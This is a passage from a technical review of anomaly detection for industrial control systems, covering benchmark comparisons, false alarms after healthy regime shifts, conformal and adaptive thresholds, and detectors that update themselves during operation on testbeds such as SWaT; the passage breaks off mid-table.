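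Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suggest why PCA performs about as well as much larger networks. They found that the leading deep detectors effectively learn linear mappings, which would mean the extra layers contribute little. Among reconstruction detectors for industrial control, the choice of architecture also makes little difference, and many published networks are larger than necessary.

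*TAB* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second large benchmark, reviewed 100 recent studies and found that more than half used at most four multichannel data sets. It also found that test conditions were unequal. Some researchers tuned their detectors on part of the test data, and some discarded the last incomplete batch of readings, so detectors with different batch sizes were not tested on the same data.

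They then ran 40 detectors on 29 multichannel data sets under uniform conditions. Deep networks and older machine-learning methods both did well. The best included the density-based DAGMM and k-nearest neighbours, which scores a reading by its distance to the most similar ones. On single-channel data, simpler methods were strongest. But k-nearest neighbours had ranked only 20th of 23 in TSB-AD's multichannel comparison, so even careful benchmarks can rank a simple, well-known method very differently.

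In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026), a case study of one real industrial process, six kinds of autoencoder had average F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.99, while isolation forest averaged 0.12. Isolation forest was the only simple method tested, and part of its poor result may come from too strict a threshold. It found at most four of the 22 anomalous processes, but raised no false alarms in the runs where it found any. Autoencoders can therefore work very well on a complicated process, but the study did not test PCA, so it's unclear whether this process needed them.

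An engineer can't rely on the top of a ranking to choose a detector, and automatic selection doesn't work well yet either. *mTSBench* (Zhou et al., 2026) tested three methods that pick a detector for a new data set, and even the best was far from optimal.

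## How a change in normal operation causes false alarms and silent failures

Any detector's threshold comes from past recordings of normal operation, but the plant keeps changing afterwards. In *CANDI*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on SWaT's normal data, and it still ranked the test readings well, with an AUC of 0.827. But its F1 was only about 0.29, whether they set the threshold to flag 0.5%, 1% or 5% of held-back normal readings. An alarm that never switched off would get about 0.21. They attribute such failures to changes in the plant, its sensors and its surroundings after training.

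### Healthy changes and their effect on residuals

Most healthy changes shift the mean of the residuals, change their spread, or change how the residuals of different channels vary together.

| Healthy change | How it arrives | Typical effect on residuals |
|---|---|---|
| New load or product | Suddenly, and it often reverses | Means move on many channels together, and correlations change |
| Season | Over weeks, and it returns every year | Means move slowly on temperatures and related channels |
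| Sensor ageing | Over months, until someone recalibrates | The mean of one channel drifts, and its spread often grows |
| Maintenance | Suddenly | Means jump on the repaired equipment's channels, and their spread may shrink |
| Altered control settings | Suddenly | The controlled channel's mean moves, and its correlation with the actuators changes |

The effect also depends on whether the model has learned how pressure rises with load. If it has, a higher load leaves little residual, but the residual can be large if the model was trained on data from only one load.

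*Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) documents two such cases at SWaT. The detector, AICrit, had learned from the plant's 2015 data, in which the water in tank T401 stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During an event in 2020, the operators let the level range from 250 to 1,000 mm, and AICrit raised false alarms. It also raised false alarms over an aged inlet valve, which took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close in 2015 and 12 to 15 seconds five years later. Raman and colleagues add that operators sometimes run a plant in manual mode and change its operating ranges to suit demand or maintenance.

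*Comparison of Industrial Control System Anomaly Detection Methods*, a 2024 benchmark on a simulated autoclave, reports that fluctuating environmental conditions were a significant challenge for the detectors it tested.

A single reading may not be enough to distinguish a healthy change from a fault. Suppose the level sensor on T401 reads 300 mm. Under the 2020 settings this is ordinary, but under the 2015 settings it could mean the tank is leaking. If all the other channels also read the same in both cases, the detector gives identical scores, however good its network is. Later readings may distinguish the two cases, because a leak makes the level fall faster than the measured flows would explain. Otherwise the engineer needs information from outside the sensor data, such as the new setpoint or a maintenance record.

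### The arithmetic of a shifted residual

Take a single residual that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the old regime. The monitor makes a decision every 30 seconds and raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 3.09, which happens on 0.1% of normal readings. Then a healthy change moves the mean up by one or two standard deviations. The last column gives the chance of flagging a reading when a fault adds another four standard deviations:

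| Regime | Threshold | Normal readings flagged | False alarms a day | Faulty readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.09 | 0.1% | 3 | 82% |
| Shifted by 1 | 3.09 | 1.8% | 53 | 97% |
| Shifted by 2 | 3.09 | 13.8% | 397 | 99.8% |
| Shifted by 2 | 5.09 | 0.1% | 3 | 82% |
| Old again | 5.09 | 0.00002% | 0.0005 | 14% |

After a shift of two, the monitor raises a false alarm every four minutes on average. The engineer also raises the threshold by two, to 5.09, which restores the original performance exactly. This is the correct response for as long as the shift lasts.

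If the plant returns to its old regime and nobody lowers the threshold again, the monitor gives only one false alarm in about five years, but it also flags only 14% of faulty readings. A long fault would still produce an occasional flag. But if the monitor needs three flagged readings in a row to raise an alarm, the chance that any three consecutive faulty readings are all flagged drops from 55% to 0.3%, assuming independent noise.

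A change in spread also causes false alarms. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation doubles, the residual exceeds 3.09 on 6.1% of readings, or 176 times a day.

Changes in correlation are harder to notice because each channel on its own can look the same as before. In the two-thermometer example, the correlation was 0.95 and the monitor flagged readings with an SPE above 0.54. Suppose the vessel mixes less well at low load and the correlation drops to 0.80. Each thermometer keeps its mean and variance, but the variance of their disagreement rises from 0.05 to 0.20, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 10%.

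### Other ways to lose the faults

Staff who get hundreds of false alarms a day may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off. Melbourne's pedestrian counts shifted enough to cause this problem when the pandemic emptied the streets in March 2020. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) replayed the counts through several detectors in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*. A fixed threshold at five standard deviations flagged 83% of the hours in the first month, although nothing was wrong with the counters. The researchers argue that slow recovery from such a shift makes operators switch a monitor off, but they did not study operators.

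A monitor can also lose sensitivity when nobody changes the threshold. Many monitors rescale each new residual by the mean and standard deviation of recent data. Suppose half of the recent data come from the old regime and half from the one shifted by two. The combined data have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, because the gap between the regimes adds to the spread. A limit of 3.09 standard deviations above the mean is then 5.37 on the original scale. In the old regime, the monitor flags only 9% of readings under the four-deviation fault, even fewer than with the raised threshold.

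Some healthy regimes make residuals smaller. If a plant runs at a low, steady load and the spread halves, the old threshold of 3.09 is more than six of the new standard deviations away. A fault that moves the residual by four of these smaller deviations gets flagged on only 1.5% of readings, compared with 82% if the engineer had set the threshold for the quiet regime. There are no false alarms to prompt a recalibration. (A controller that compensates for a fault can also keep residuals small.)

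Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, measured an apparent silent failure on SWaT. They trained a neural network on the 2015 data and scored each reading by how much its error had risen since the previous one. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of normal readings. With one decision every ten seconds, this gives a false alarm about every three hours. On normal data from 2017, the false-positive rate rose to about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour. The same few sensors kept causing the alarms.

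The team then kept the network but reset the threshold using the 2017 data. This restored the intended false-positive rate on recordings from 2019, but the monitor, which had detected 20 of 41 attacks in 2015, no longer detected attacks well. Training a new network on the 2017 data had the same result.

The evidence is limited because the two 2019 recordings contain only 11 attacks in eight hours. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that someone had changed the testbed's configuration between 2015 and 2019, a problem that a new threshold cannot correct. Even so, an operator who looked only at the false-positive rate would have had no reason to doubt the monitor.

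### Five detectors and a check for a stale reference

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It analyzes the saved residuals of five detectors on each of three data sets, SWaT, WADI and HAI, for a total of 15 detector and data set pairs. Four of the detectors, GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF, use neural networks to predict or reconstruct the readings. The fifth, GeCo, fits an equation to each channel.

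To compare the detectors, they calculated a normalised error for each reading from its residuals r:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

The score e is half of Hotelling's T² applied to the residuals, using the mean μ and covariance Σ of the residuals in normal training data. The LSTM autoencoder of Malhotra and colleagues also applies T² to residuals. If a detector outputs p residuals with the same mean and covariance as in training, e averages p/2.

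A threshold set at the 99th percentile of e in the training data should flag about 1% of normal readings. On SWaT's test recording, it flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings for the four neural detectors and 1.3% for GeCo. All five detectors were tested on the same plant behaviour, so the difference must come from how each one represents it.

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who introduced GeCo in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, wanted a monitor whose alarms an operator could understand. They report that experts from Singapore's water authority had failed to derive a full model of SWaT after months of work. GeCo automates the task. For each channel, it tries many combinations of the other channels in simple templates that add or multiply them, fits the coefficients to normal data, and keeps the equation with the smallest squared error. For the water level in SWaT's first tank, it found:

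next level = 1.0 × current level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

With an inflow of 2.5 and an outflow of 2.0, the level should rise by about 0.095 per step. GeCo adds up the differences between predicted and measured values and raises an alarm when the total gets too large.

The equation predicts a change in level, so it holds at 300 mm as well as at 900 mm. A neural network trained only on levels from 800 to 1,000 mm may not be accurate outside that range. This difference probably explains much of GeCo's stability, although Shi and colleagues did not test the cause. On WADI, however, GeCo's normalised error had an AUC of only 0.675, compared with 0.886 for NSIBF.

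Shi and colleagues then tried two repairs on SWaT. The first kept the reference but reset the threshold every hour to the 99th percentile of the previous 12 hours or so. The second also refreshed the reference by recalculating μ and Σ from the residuals of a similar 12-hour window. They left the networks themselves unchanged. Each cell gives the share of attack readings flagged, then the share of normal readings flagged:

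| Detector | Training threshold | Moving threshold | Refreshed reference and moving threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

Every repair lowered the neural detectors' false-positive rate from about 80%, but the effect on attack detection varied widely. Refreshing the reference worked very well for FuSAGNet, and a moving threshold was enough for NSIBF. With a moving threshold, TranAD flagged attack readings less often than normal ones.

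GeCo did not need a repair. Refreshing its reference cut its recall from 69% to 5% but barely changed its false-positive rate, so an operator who watched only the false-alarm count would not have noticed the drop in recall.

Some of this loss comes from SWaT's ten-hour attack, which a moving 12-hour window gradually includes in its baseline of normal operation. Most of the attack readings come from that one attack, so the figures are a better measure of how far the repairs come to treat a long fault as normal than of how many faults an operator would miss.

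It would help to know beforehand whether a reference is stale. The check that Shi and colleagues propose uses no attack labels:

1. Split the new recording into blocks of one hour.
2. Take the median of e in each block and divide it by p/2.
3. Take the median of the results over all the blocks.

Taking medians twice stops short bursts, including most attacks, from dominating the result. A value near 1 means that a typical hour still resembles the training data. The rule is to keep the reference if the value is below 3 and consider refreshing it if the value is above 10. On HAI, all five detectors had values of about 1 or less. On SWaT, the four neural detectors ranged from 63 to about 8,700, while GeCo had 0.18. On WADI, three detectors had values in the tens of millions, because the normalised error had jumped and stayed high.

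For refreshing, they added a safeguard that pauses the updates for up to a day when more than 20% of the last hour's readings look abnormal. All eight pairs with values below 3 had a lower AUC after refreshing. Of the seven with values above 10, four improved, three of them on WADI by 0.20 to 0.34. The other three, all on SWaT, lost between 0.002 and 0.037. The average AUCs were:

| Policy | All 15 pairs | 12 pairs not used to set the limits |
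|---|---|---|
| Never refresh | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always refresh | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Refresh only when the check recommends it | 0.809 | 0.805 |

Refreshing every reference was hardly better than doing nothing, because the losses on good references cancelled most of the gains on stale ones. The exact choice of 3 and 10 as limits mattered little, since no pair had a value between 1.94 and 62.5.

The selective policy has a convincing advantage on these recordings, but an operator could not have obtained it as described, because the check relies on a summary of the whole test recording and an operator has to decide during the run. The 12 pairs in the right-hand column also come from the same three data sets as the pairs used to set the limits.

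Shi and colleagues also tried the check on another kind of plant, using recordings of batch distillation, where each run is short, and a ten-minute window for the reference. The check selected 17 recordings for refreshing, which made the results worse on eight, improved them on five and changed them only slightly on four. A batch passes through very different phases, so the last ten minutes may not resemble the next ten, but the trial changed too many things at once to identify the reason.

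The check also detects only increases in error. GeCo's value on WADI was 0.005, so its typical residuals there were far smaller than its reference implied. Under the check's rule, the reference should be kept, and refreshing it did make the AUC worse. But a quiet regime in which the old threshold is much too high could produce the same low value, so engineers who use the check should also investigate values far below 1.

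### Conformal calibration and its guarantee

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee about false alarms. It works with any anomaly score, including one from a neural network, and does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. In *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, Burger (2025) uses it to set the limits of industrial control charts. The engineer chooses a false-positive rate α, scores n normal readings not used in training, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

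With a week's 20,160 scores and an α of 0.1%, the threshold is the 20,141st smallest score. A new normal reading brings the total to 20,161 scores, and its score exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the 20 highest. If the new score is equally likely to have any rank, the probability of this is 20 / 20,161, or just under 0.1%.

The proof requires only that every rank is equally likely, which follows from a condition called exchangeability. Readings are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Burger describes this as a formal version of a stable process that is under control. The condition also allows some variety, because a plant that switched between two regimes at random for every reading would satisfy it.

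A regime shift breaks the condition because the new scores tend to rank higher than the old ones. After the two-deviation shift in the threshold example, the false-positive rate is about 14%, and calibration does not prevent this. Burger warns that calibration data that do not represent the process compromise the guarantee.

Ordinary plant data also fit the condition poorly, because consecutive readings resemble each other and shuffling them would destroy that pattern. On HAI, where the check found no stale reference, Shi and colleagues used normal data to set a threshold intended to flag 0.5% of readings. It flagged 2.19% of normal test readings, more than four times the intended rate.

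Even when the false-positive guarantee holds, it applies only on average over the calibration and test data. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which describes an autoencoder monitor for a space launcher, points out this limit, which means that all the false alarms can still come from one regime, such as a cleaning cycle. The guarantee also doesn't cover recall, because conformal calibration would deliver exactly the promised false-positive rate even if the anomaly score were a random number.

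Strict guarantees also require a lot of data. Koistinen and colleagues set their threshold this way and could not guarantee a false-alarm rate below 0.1% with the normal data they had. They cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many for industry. To guarantee that rate with one decision every ten seconds, an engineer would need at least six months of normal calibration data, because the threshold's rank must not exceed n, the number of calibration scores.

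In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) applied the method to a simulated car whose emergency brake relies on a camera. They trained a variational autoencoder on 8,160 images with little or no rain and calibrated it on another 2,040. For each new score, they calculated a p-value, the share of calibration scores that were at least as high. Flagging every p-value below α is nearly the same as using the conformal threshold.

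Single p-values caused too many false alarms, for instance when the car passed a speed-limit sign that the network reproduced badly. The monitor therefore combines several p-values into one number, called a martingale. In a simple version, each p-value p multiplies the martingale by 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so ten of them in a row multiply it by almost ten million. The monitor adds up evidence from the martingale values over time and raises an alarm when the sum is too high.

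The monitor was tested in 200 simulated drives, 92 of which had heavier rain than the training images. With the best settings, it detected the heavier rain in all 92, in less than a second on average, and raised no false alarms in the other 108. This is a strong result for a gradual change that affects the whole image. But the final alarm threshold was chosen by searching for settings that gave a short delay, so the conformal guarantee applies to the individual p-values and not to the alarms a driver would get.

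The martingale also does not detect residuals that shrink. A p-value of 0.9 multiplies the total by 0.53, and ten in a row reduce it to less than two thousandths of its starting value. If a sensor froze and its readings became very easy to reproduce, its p-values would all be close to 1. The martingale would then fall, which would count as unusually good evidence of normal operation. Under exchangeability, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an engineer could add a second test for too many high ones.

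### Thresholds that follow the alarm rate

Researchers have tried to keep the false-positive rate on target when exchangeability fails. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives calibration scores different weights to account for shifts in the data. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the threshold or α after every decision.

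In the Melbourne replay, the adaptive version recovered from the pandemic shift much sooner than a fixed conformal threshold on the same model:

| Method | Hours flagged, first month | Hours flagged, whole 19 months | Days to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, five standard deviations | 83% | 36% | never |
| GDN | 71% | 29% | 94 |
| Fixed conformal threshold | 68% | 27% | 88 |
| Adaptive conformal threshold | 42% | 6% | 19 |

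Even the adaptive threshold flagged 42% of the first month. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues do not call this a success. They say that in the first days nobody could have used the available data to tell empty streets from a coordinated attack on the counters. A public health order would have explained the drop in counts, but it was not among the model's inputs.

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, worked out what such a threshold costs in missed faults. The rule is:

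next threshold = threshold + η (alarm − α)

Here "alarm" is 1 if the monitor has just raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the threshold moves. With α at 0.001 and η at 0.1 standard deviations, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0999 standard deviations and each decision without an alarm lowers it by 0.0001. One alarm therefore offsets 999 decisions without one, and the long-run alarm rate settles at 0.1%.

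This happens whatever the sensor is measuring. If the sensor freezes, the threshold falls until it reaches the frozen value and triggers an alarm. The alarm raises the threshold again, and the cycle repeats. At 2,880 decisions a day, a monitor on a dead sensor would still raise its usual three alarms a day.

By Atarmla's result, the number of extra alarms from a lasting step equals its height divided by η, so a sudden four-deviation fault causes 40, which should be enough for an attentive operator to notice. The threshold has then risen by four deviations, and the alarm rate returns to normal although the fault is still there. The return to an old regime is more dangerous because the threshold falls slowly. After a two-deviation shift ends, the threshold takes about a week to fall from 5.09 to 3.09, and for the first part of that week the monitor misses most readings taken during a four-deviation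 fault.

Slow faults cause the fewest alarms per day. A fault that grows by 0.29 standard deviations a day adds about three alarms a day, however large it has become, because the threshold rises by the same amount. After a month the fault has reached 8.6 standard deviations, and a fixed threshold of 3.09 would flag practically every reading. An engineer could catch the drift by plotting the threshold, but the plot would look the same if the sensor had merely aged.

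Atarmla also proved a limit that applies to every monitor, including those with no moving threshold. Suppose a monitor must keep its false-positive rate at or below α for any healthy drift of up to 0.1 degrees a day, in either direction. A fault that warms the equipment by 0.1 degrees a day produces the same readings as a healthy drift, so the monitor cannot flag it with a probability above α, however long it runs. The same limit applies to a fault that warms the equipment by 0.2 degrees a day if healthy cooling of 0.1 degrees a day cancels half of it.

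Atarmla calls all faults up to twice the tolerated speed invisible, but for faults above the tolerated speed, its proof covers only the case in which a healthy drift runs in the opposite direction. If the equipment is otherwise steady, a monitor can detect a warming of 0.2 degrees a day because it is faster than any healthy drift. The slower fault can't be detected from these readings alone, so the engineer would need another measurement, such as the outdoor temperature, to find out whether the weather could have caused the warming.

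## Updating a detector while it runs, and what that can hide

A monitor that updates itself during operation learns from the same readings that it checks for faults. When a plant moves to a new load, readings from the new regime arrive unlabeled and mixed with those from any fault that begins in the meantime. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes the goal for tabular data as capturing the new normal patterns without contamination from the anomalies. The monitor keeps raising false alarms if the update leaves out the new regime, and it stops flagging the fault if the update treats the fault's readings as normal.

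### Moving averages

The simplest update replaces a channel's fixed mean with a moving average. For example, the average might take in 1% of each new reading:

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × reading

The residual is the reading minus the old average, and each update moves the average by 1% of the residual. Suppose a faulty sensor drifts upwards by 0.01 standard deviations per reading. The average rises too, but lags behind. After t readings, the residual is 1 − 0.99ᵗ standard deviations on average. It levels off at one standard deviation because the average then rises as fast as the sensor drifts. After 1,000 readings, or about eight hours at one reading every 30 seconds, the sensor is off by ten standard deviations, but the residual is only about one.

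With a threshold of 3.09, the monitor flags about 15 of those 1,000 readings, compared with one in normal operation. A monitor with a fixed mean would flag about 690. When a technician replaces the sensor, the moving average is nine deviations too high, so the first correct readings look far too low, and a two-sided monitor would raise its clearest alarm after the repair.

The residual settles at the drift per reading divided by the share that the average takes in. A slower average exposes the fault but also takes longer to adjust to a healthy change:

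| Share of each reading taken in | Residual after 1,000 readings of drift | Time to adjust to a healthy shift of two deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 14 minutes |
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 6.3 | 25 hours |

The last column gives the time until the average is within 0.1 deviations of the new level. No setting is right for both cases, because the speed of a change doesn't show whether it is healthy.

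### Thresholds refitted to extreme values

An engineer can also keep the model fixed and update the threshold. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues introduced two methods for this in 2017, SPOT and DSPOT, in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. SPOT stands for streaming peaks over threshold. It uses a result from statistics that the highest values of almost any distribution follow a similar curve, called the generalized Pareto distribution. SPOT fits this curve to the amounts by which the highest scores exceed a preliminary level t, often the 98th percentile. For a target false-positive rate q, the alarm threshold is

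z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of scores so far, N is the number above t, and σ and γ are the scale and shape of the fitted curve. When γ is close to zero, the formula becomes z = t + σ × log(N/(qn)).

About 403 of a week's 20,160 scores lie above the 98th percentile. If σ is 0.5, a target of 0.1% puts the threshold 1.5 above t, and a target of 0.001% puts it 3.8 above t. On average, only 0.2 scores a week are as extreme as the second threshold, so that threshold is only as accurate as the fit at the upper end, as with SelfOracle's fitted curve.

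SPOT then raises an alarm for each new score above z and leaves that score out of the fit. It adds a score between t and z to the peaks and refits the curve. For a score below t, it only increases the count n. DSPOT also corrects for drift by first subtracting the average of the most recent readings that raised no alarm.

Leaving out flagged readings stops a sudden large fault from raising the threshold, but it also stops the monitor from adapting to a sudden healthy change. If normal operation jumps by six deviations, DSPOT flags nearly every reading and its average stays where it was. A slow fault still enters the average. With an average over the last 199 readings, the residual of the drifting sensor from the first example again settles at 1.

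### Periodic retraining

An engineer can update the network itself by retraining it at intervals on a window of recent readings. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten variational autoencoders. Each continues training after every 1,000 to 3,000 readings, on a recent window of about that length, and resets its threshold to the mean error in the window plus one standard deviation. The windows differ in length because, in tests, a single network recovered sooner after a drift with a window of 100 readings but eventually did better with one of 2,000.

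A second mechanism handles larger changes. For each network, a statistical test compares the errors on the latest 200 or so readings with those on a reference window. When a test first gives a p-value below 0.01, the system starts storing incoming readings. If the p-values of all ten tests then fall below 0.001, it declares a drift, discards every network and trains ten new ones on the stored readings. Requiring all ten tests to agree prevents the system from discarding well-trained networks by mistake. With only one test, a false drift alarm made it do this, and its performance dropped.

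Li and colleagues tried the method on ten data sets and measured the AUC over a moving window of 1,000 readings. The average AUC was 0.63 for a network that was never updated, 0.71 for the ensemble with periodic retraining, and 0.82 with the drift tests added. The improvement in ranking is large, but the thresholds are much too low for a control room. The full system flagged between 6% and 34% of normal readings. On simulated machine vibration, the only industrial data in the comparison, it flagged 23%, which would mean about 660 false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. Such rates are to be expected when the limit is only one standard deviation above the mean and any one of the ten networks can raise the alarm.

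The synthetic tests also reward a behaviour that would be dangerous in a plant. In three of them, the normal and anomalous regions swap places at the drift; in one of these, normal points lie inside a circle before the drift and outside it afterwards. The ensemble can succeed only by learning to treat whichever kind of reading is now common as normal. In a plant, it could learn to treat a fault that lasts for days as normal too.

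### M2N2 and CANDI

Test-time adaptation updates a detector's parameters while it runs, using the incoming unlabelled data, usually in small steps after each window or batch. M2N2, which Kim, Park and Choo published in 2024, was an early method of this kind for time series. It keeps a moving average of each channel and subtracts it from the incoming window, so the autoencoder reconstructs only what remains. It then adjusts all the network's weights to reduce the reconstruction error on readings that score below the threshold.

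Subtracting the trend removes many healthy shifts before they reach the network, but it also removes slow faults. If the moving average gives each new reading a weight of 1%, the drifting sensor's readings reach the autoencoder with an offset of one deviation instead of ten.

In CANDI, Kim and colleagues tried to learn from flagged readings as well. They argue that false positives are the most useful examples, since they show where the model's picture of normal operation is incomplete. The difficulty is to distinguish them from real faults without labels. CANDI does this in four steps:

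1. Before operation, collect the normal validation windows that score above the threshold, and store their codes. These windows are known false positives.
2. When a new window scores above the threshold, measure the distance from its code to the nearest stored one, scaled by the usual spread of the codes.
3. If the distance is very small, treat the window as a probable false positive and use it for training.
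4. Also train on unflagged windows whose codes are close to those of validation windows with middling scores.

CANDI keeps the autoencoder's weights fixed and trains only two small added modules, one that corrects the window before it enters the autoencoder and one that corrects the reproduction. Each module combines information across time and channels. Because the autoencoder doesn't change, the meaning of its codes stays roughly stable, which the distance test depends on. In a variant that still selected probable false positives but updated the whole network, F1 on SWaT fell to 0.22, below the frozen detector's 0.29.

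Both methods improved on the frozen detector:

| Data and measure (Kim and colleagues) | Frozen | M2N2 | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, AUC | 0.827 | 0.891 | 0.889 |
| SWaT, F1 | 0.291 | 0.711 | 0.752 |
| Server 1-7, AUC | 0.883 | 0.901 | 0.922 |
| Server 1-7, F1 | 0.103 | 0.662 | 0.107 |
| Server 3-2, AUC | 0.451 | 0.573 | 0.717 |
| Server 3-2, F1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

These figures use a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings. On SWaT, the gains are large and the two methods perform nearly equally. The server results show that better ranking does not guarantee useful alarms. CANDI adapts the model but not the threshold, so its F1 can stay near that of the frozen detector even when its AUC is much higher.

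Kim and colleagues also ran CANDI on the 200 multichannel series of the TSB-AD benchmark, where its VUS-PR was 0.42, compared with 0.32 for M2N2. The best detectors in the original comparison, including PCA, had scored 0.31, so CANDI's result is strong evidence that adaptation can help on varied data.

Their headline claim, an AUC gain of 14% over M2N2 with less than 2% of the test data, combines results from two versions of the method. On the server where the full version gained 14%, it trained on 48% of the data, and the version that trained on only 1.5% gained about 8%.

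Faults also got through the selection. On server 1-8, the full version trained on 675 of the 943 anomalous samples in the test, or 72%. Anomalies made up 3.5% of its training samples and 4.0% of the whole stream, so selection hardly made the data cleaner. Even so, the AUC rose from 0.719 to 0.867. A few faults among many normal samples may do little harm, although the AUC could have risen even if the detector no longer flags one kind of fault.

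### Learning only from readings already judged normal

Training only on unflagged readings seems cautious, but the detector chooses those readings with the model that needs correcting. Take a residual with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the update uses only readings below the 95th percentile of the old regime. After a healthy upward shift, this is how many of the day's 2,880 readings remain available:

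| Healthy shift, in standard deviations | Share available for training | Readings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2,736 |
| 1 | 74% | 2,130 |
| 2 | 36% | 1,040 |
| 3 | 9% | 250 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 1 |

The larger the shift, the fewer readings the detector can learn from. These readings are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones that look most like the old regime. After a shift of two, they average only 0.96. Training on them moves the model part of the way towards the new regime, which lets more readings through, and repeated updates can eventually bring it close. After a shift of five, so few readings get through that this process hardly starts.

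If a fault grows slowly enough, its early readings are below the threshold, so the model learns them. This lowers the scores of the slightly worse readings that follow. The rule therefore keeps the model from learning sudden healthy changes but lets it learn slow faults.

CANDI loosens the rule by accepting some flagged windows, but only those that resemble false positives from the old data. If a new product puts the plant in a state far from anything in the validation set, the codes of the new windows will probably be far from the stored codes, and CANDI will leave those windows out.

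### Stored patterns and longer histories

Some detectors respond to change without adjusting a network's weights. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) introduced AnDri, which uses clustering instead of a neural network. AnDri groups short stretches of past data by shape and closeness in time, and stores each group's average as a normal pattern. During operation, a pattern is active if recent data have matched it often enough. Each new stretch's anomaly score is its distance from the nearest active pattern.

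If a plant returns to an old regime, AnDri reactivates the stored pattern, whereas a network retrained on recent data may have lost it. AnDri also deactivates patterns, so a night-time pattern that appears in the middle of a working day gets a high anomaly score even though it would be normal at night. However, when a regime returns, its first readings score as anomalous until AnDri reactivates the pattern. An operator who can wait for a few more readings before each decision avoids some of these false alarms.

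When no pattern is active, AnDri clusters the recent data to find a new one. By default, a cluster must contain at least about 1% of the data to count as normal. In tests on rainfall records, a smaller minimum let short bursts of abnormal rain become normal patterns at one weather station. A larger minimum delays this but cannot prevent it, because a fault that repeats steadily for long enough also forms a large, compact cluster.

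Park and colleagues tested CANDI on the same data. AnDri had the higher AUC on all four single-channel sets, for example 0.82 against 0.64 on motorway traffic. On two multichannel sets, which are more relevant to a plant, AnDri did no better than CANDI. It treats each channel in these sets separately and combines the scores. On one of them, a simulated dynamic system, both had an AUC of 0.69, but CANDI's best F1 was 0.34 and AnDri's was 0.24.

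*MORA*, the detector of Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), does not update at all during operation. It reconstructs the latest short window twice, once from the window alone and once from a longer history that ends at the same moment. On server data, the two lengths were 16 and 320 readings. The score is

score = local error − γ × (local error − error with history)

where a small network sets γ between 0 and 1. MORA applies the correction only if the history reduces the error, so history can lower a score but never raise it. With a local error of 9, an error of 2 with history and a γ of 0.8, the score falls to 3.4. If the error with history were 11, the score would stay at 9.

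Because the weights are fixed, a fault can't gradually change the model, but it can still enter the history. A long window that already contains two hours of sensor drift may help the decoder reproduce the next few minutes of that drift, which would lower the score just as a healthy trend would.

MORA had the best average rank of 24 methods on four data sets, none of them from an industrial plant. Mou and colleagues compared F1 scores at each method's best threshold, and finding that threshold requires labels. On two of the sets, removing the history lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.672 on server data and from 0.7484 to 0.7481 on records from a data-processing system. Most of MORA's lead on those two sets must therefore come from other parts of the design.

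### An experiment with perfect selection

If faults in the training data were the main obstacle, a detector that trained only on normal readings should improve reliably. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested this with an autoencoder that read windows of 12 readings. They used nine families of benchmark data, four optimizer settings and five random starts, for a total of 180 combinations. (An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight changes.)

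For each combination, they compared three versions of the same trained network. One stayed frozen. Another updated itself after every window, using readings with scores below the 95th percentile of normal validation scores. The third updated the same way but selected normal readings using the benchmark's labels, which no operator would have. Both updating versions scored each window before learning from it.

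They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, without point adjustment, and counted a rise of more than 0.005 over the frozen version as a clear gain. The 180 combinations divided as follows:

| Clear gain over the frozen detector (Mao and colleagues) | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With both kinds of update | 27 | 15% |
| Only when labels selected the readings | 63 | 35% |
| With neither | 90 | 50% |
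| Only with the detector's own selection | 0 | 0% |

Better selection would therefore have rescued many failed updates, but even perfect selection produced no clear gain in half of the combinations. With labels, the effects ranged from −0.22 to +0.58. The type of data mattered much more than the optimizer or the random start:

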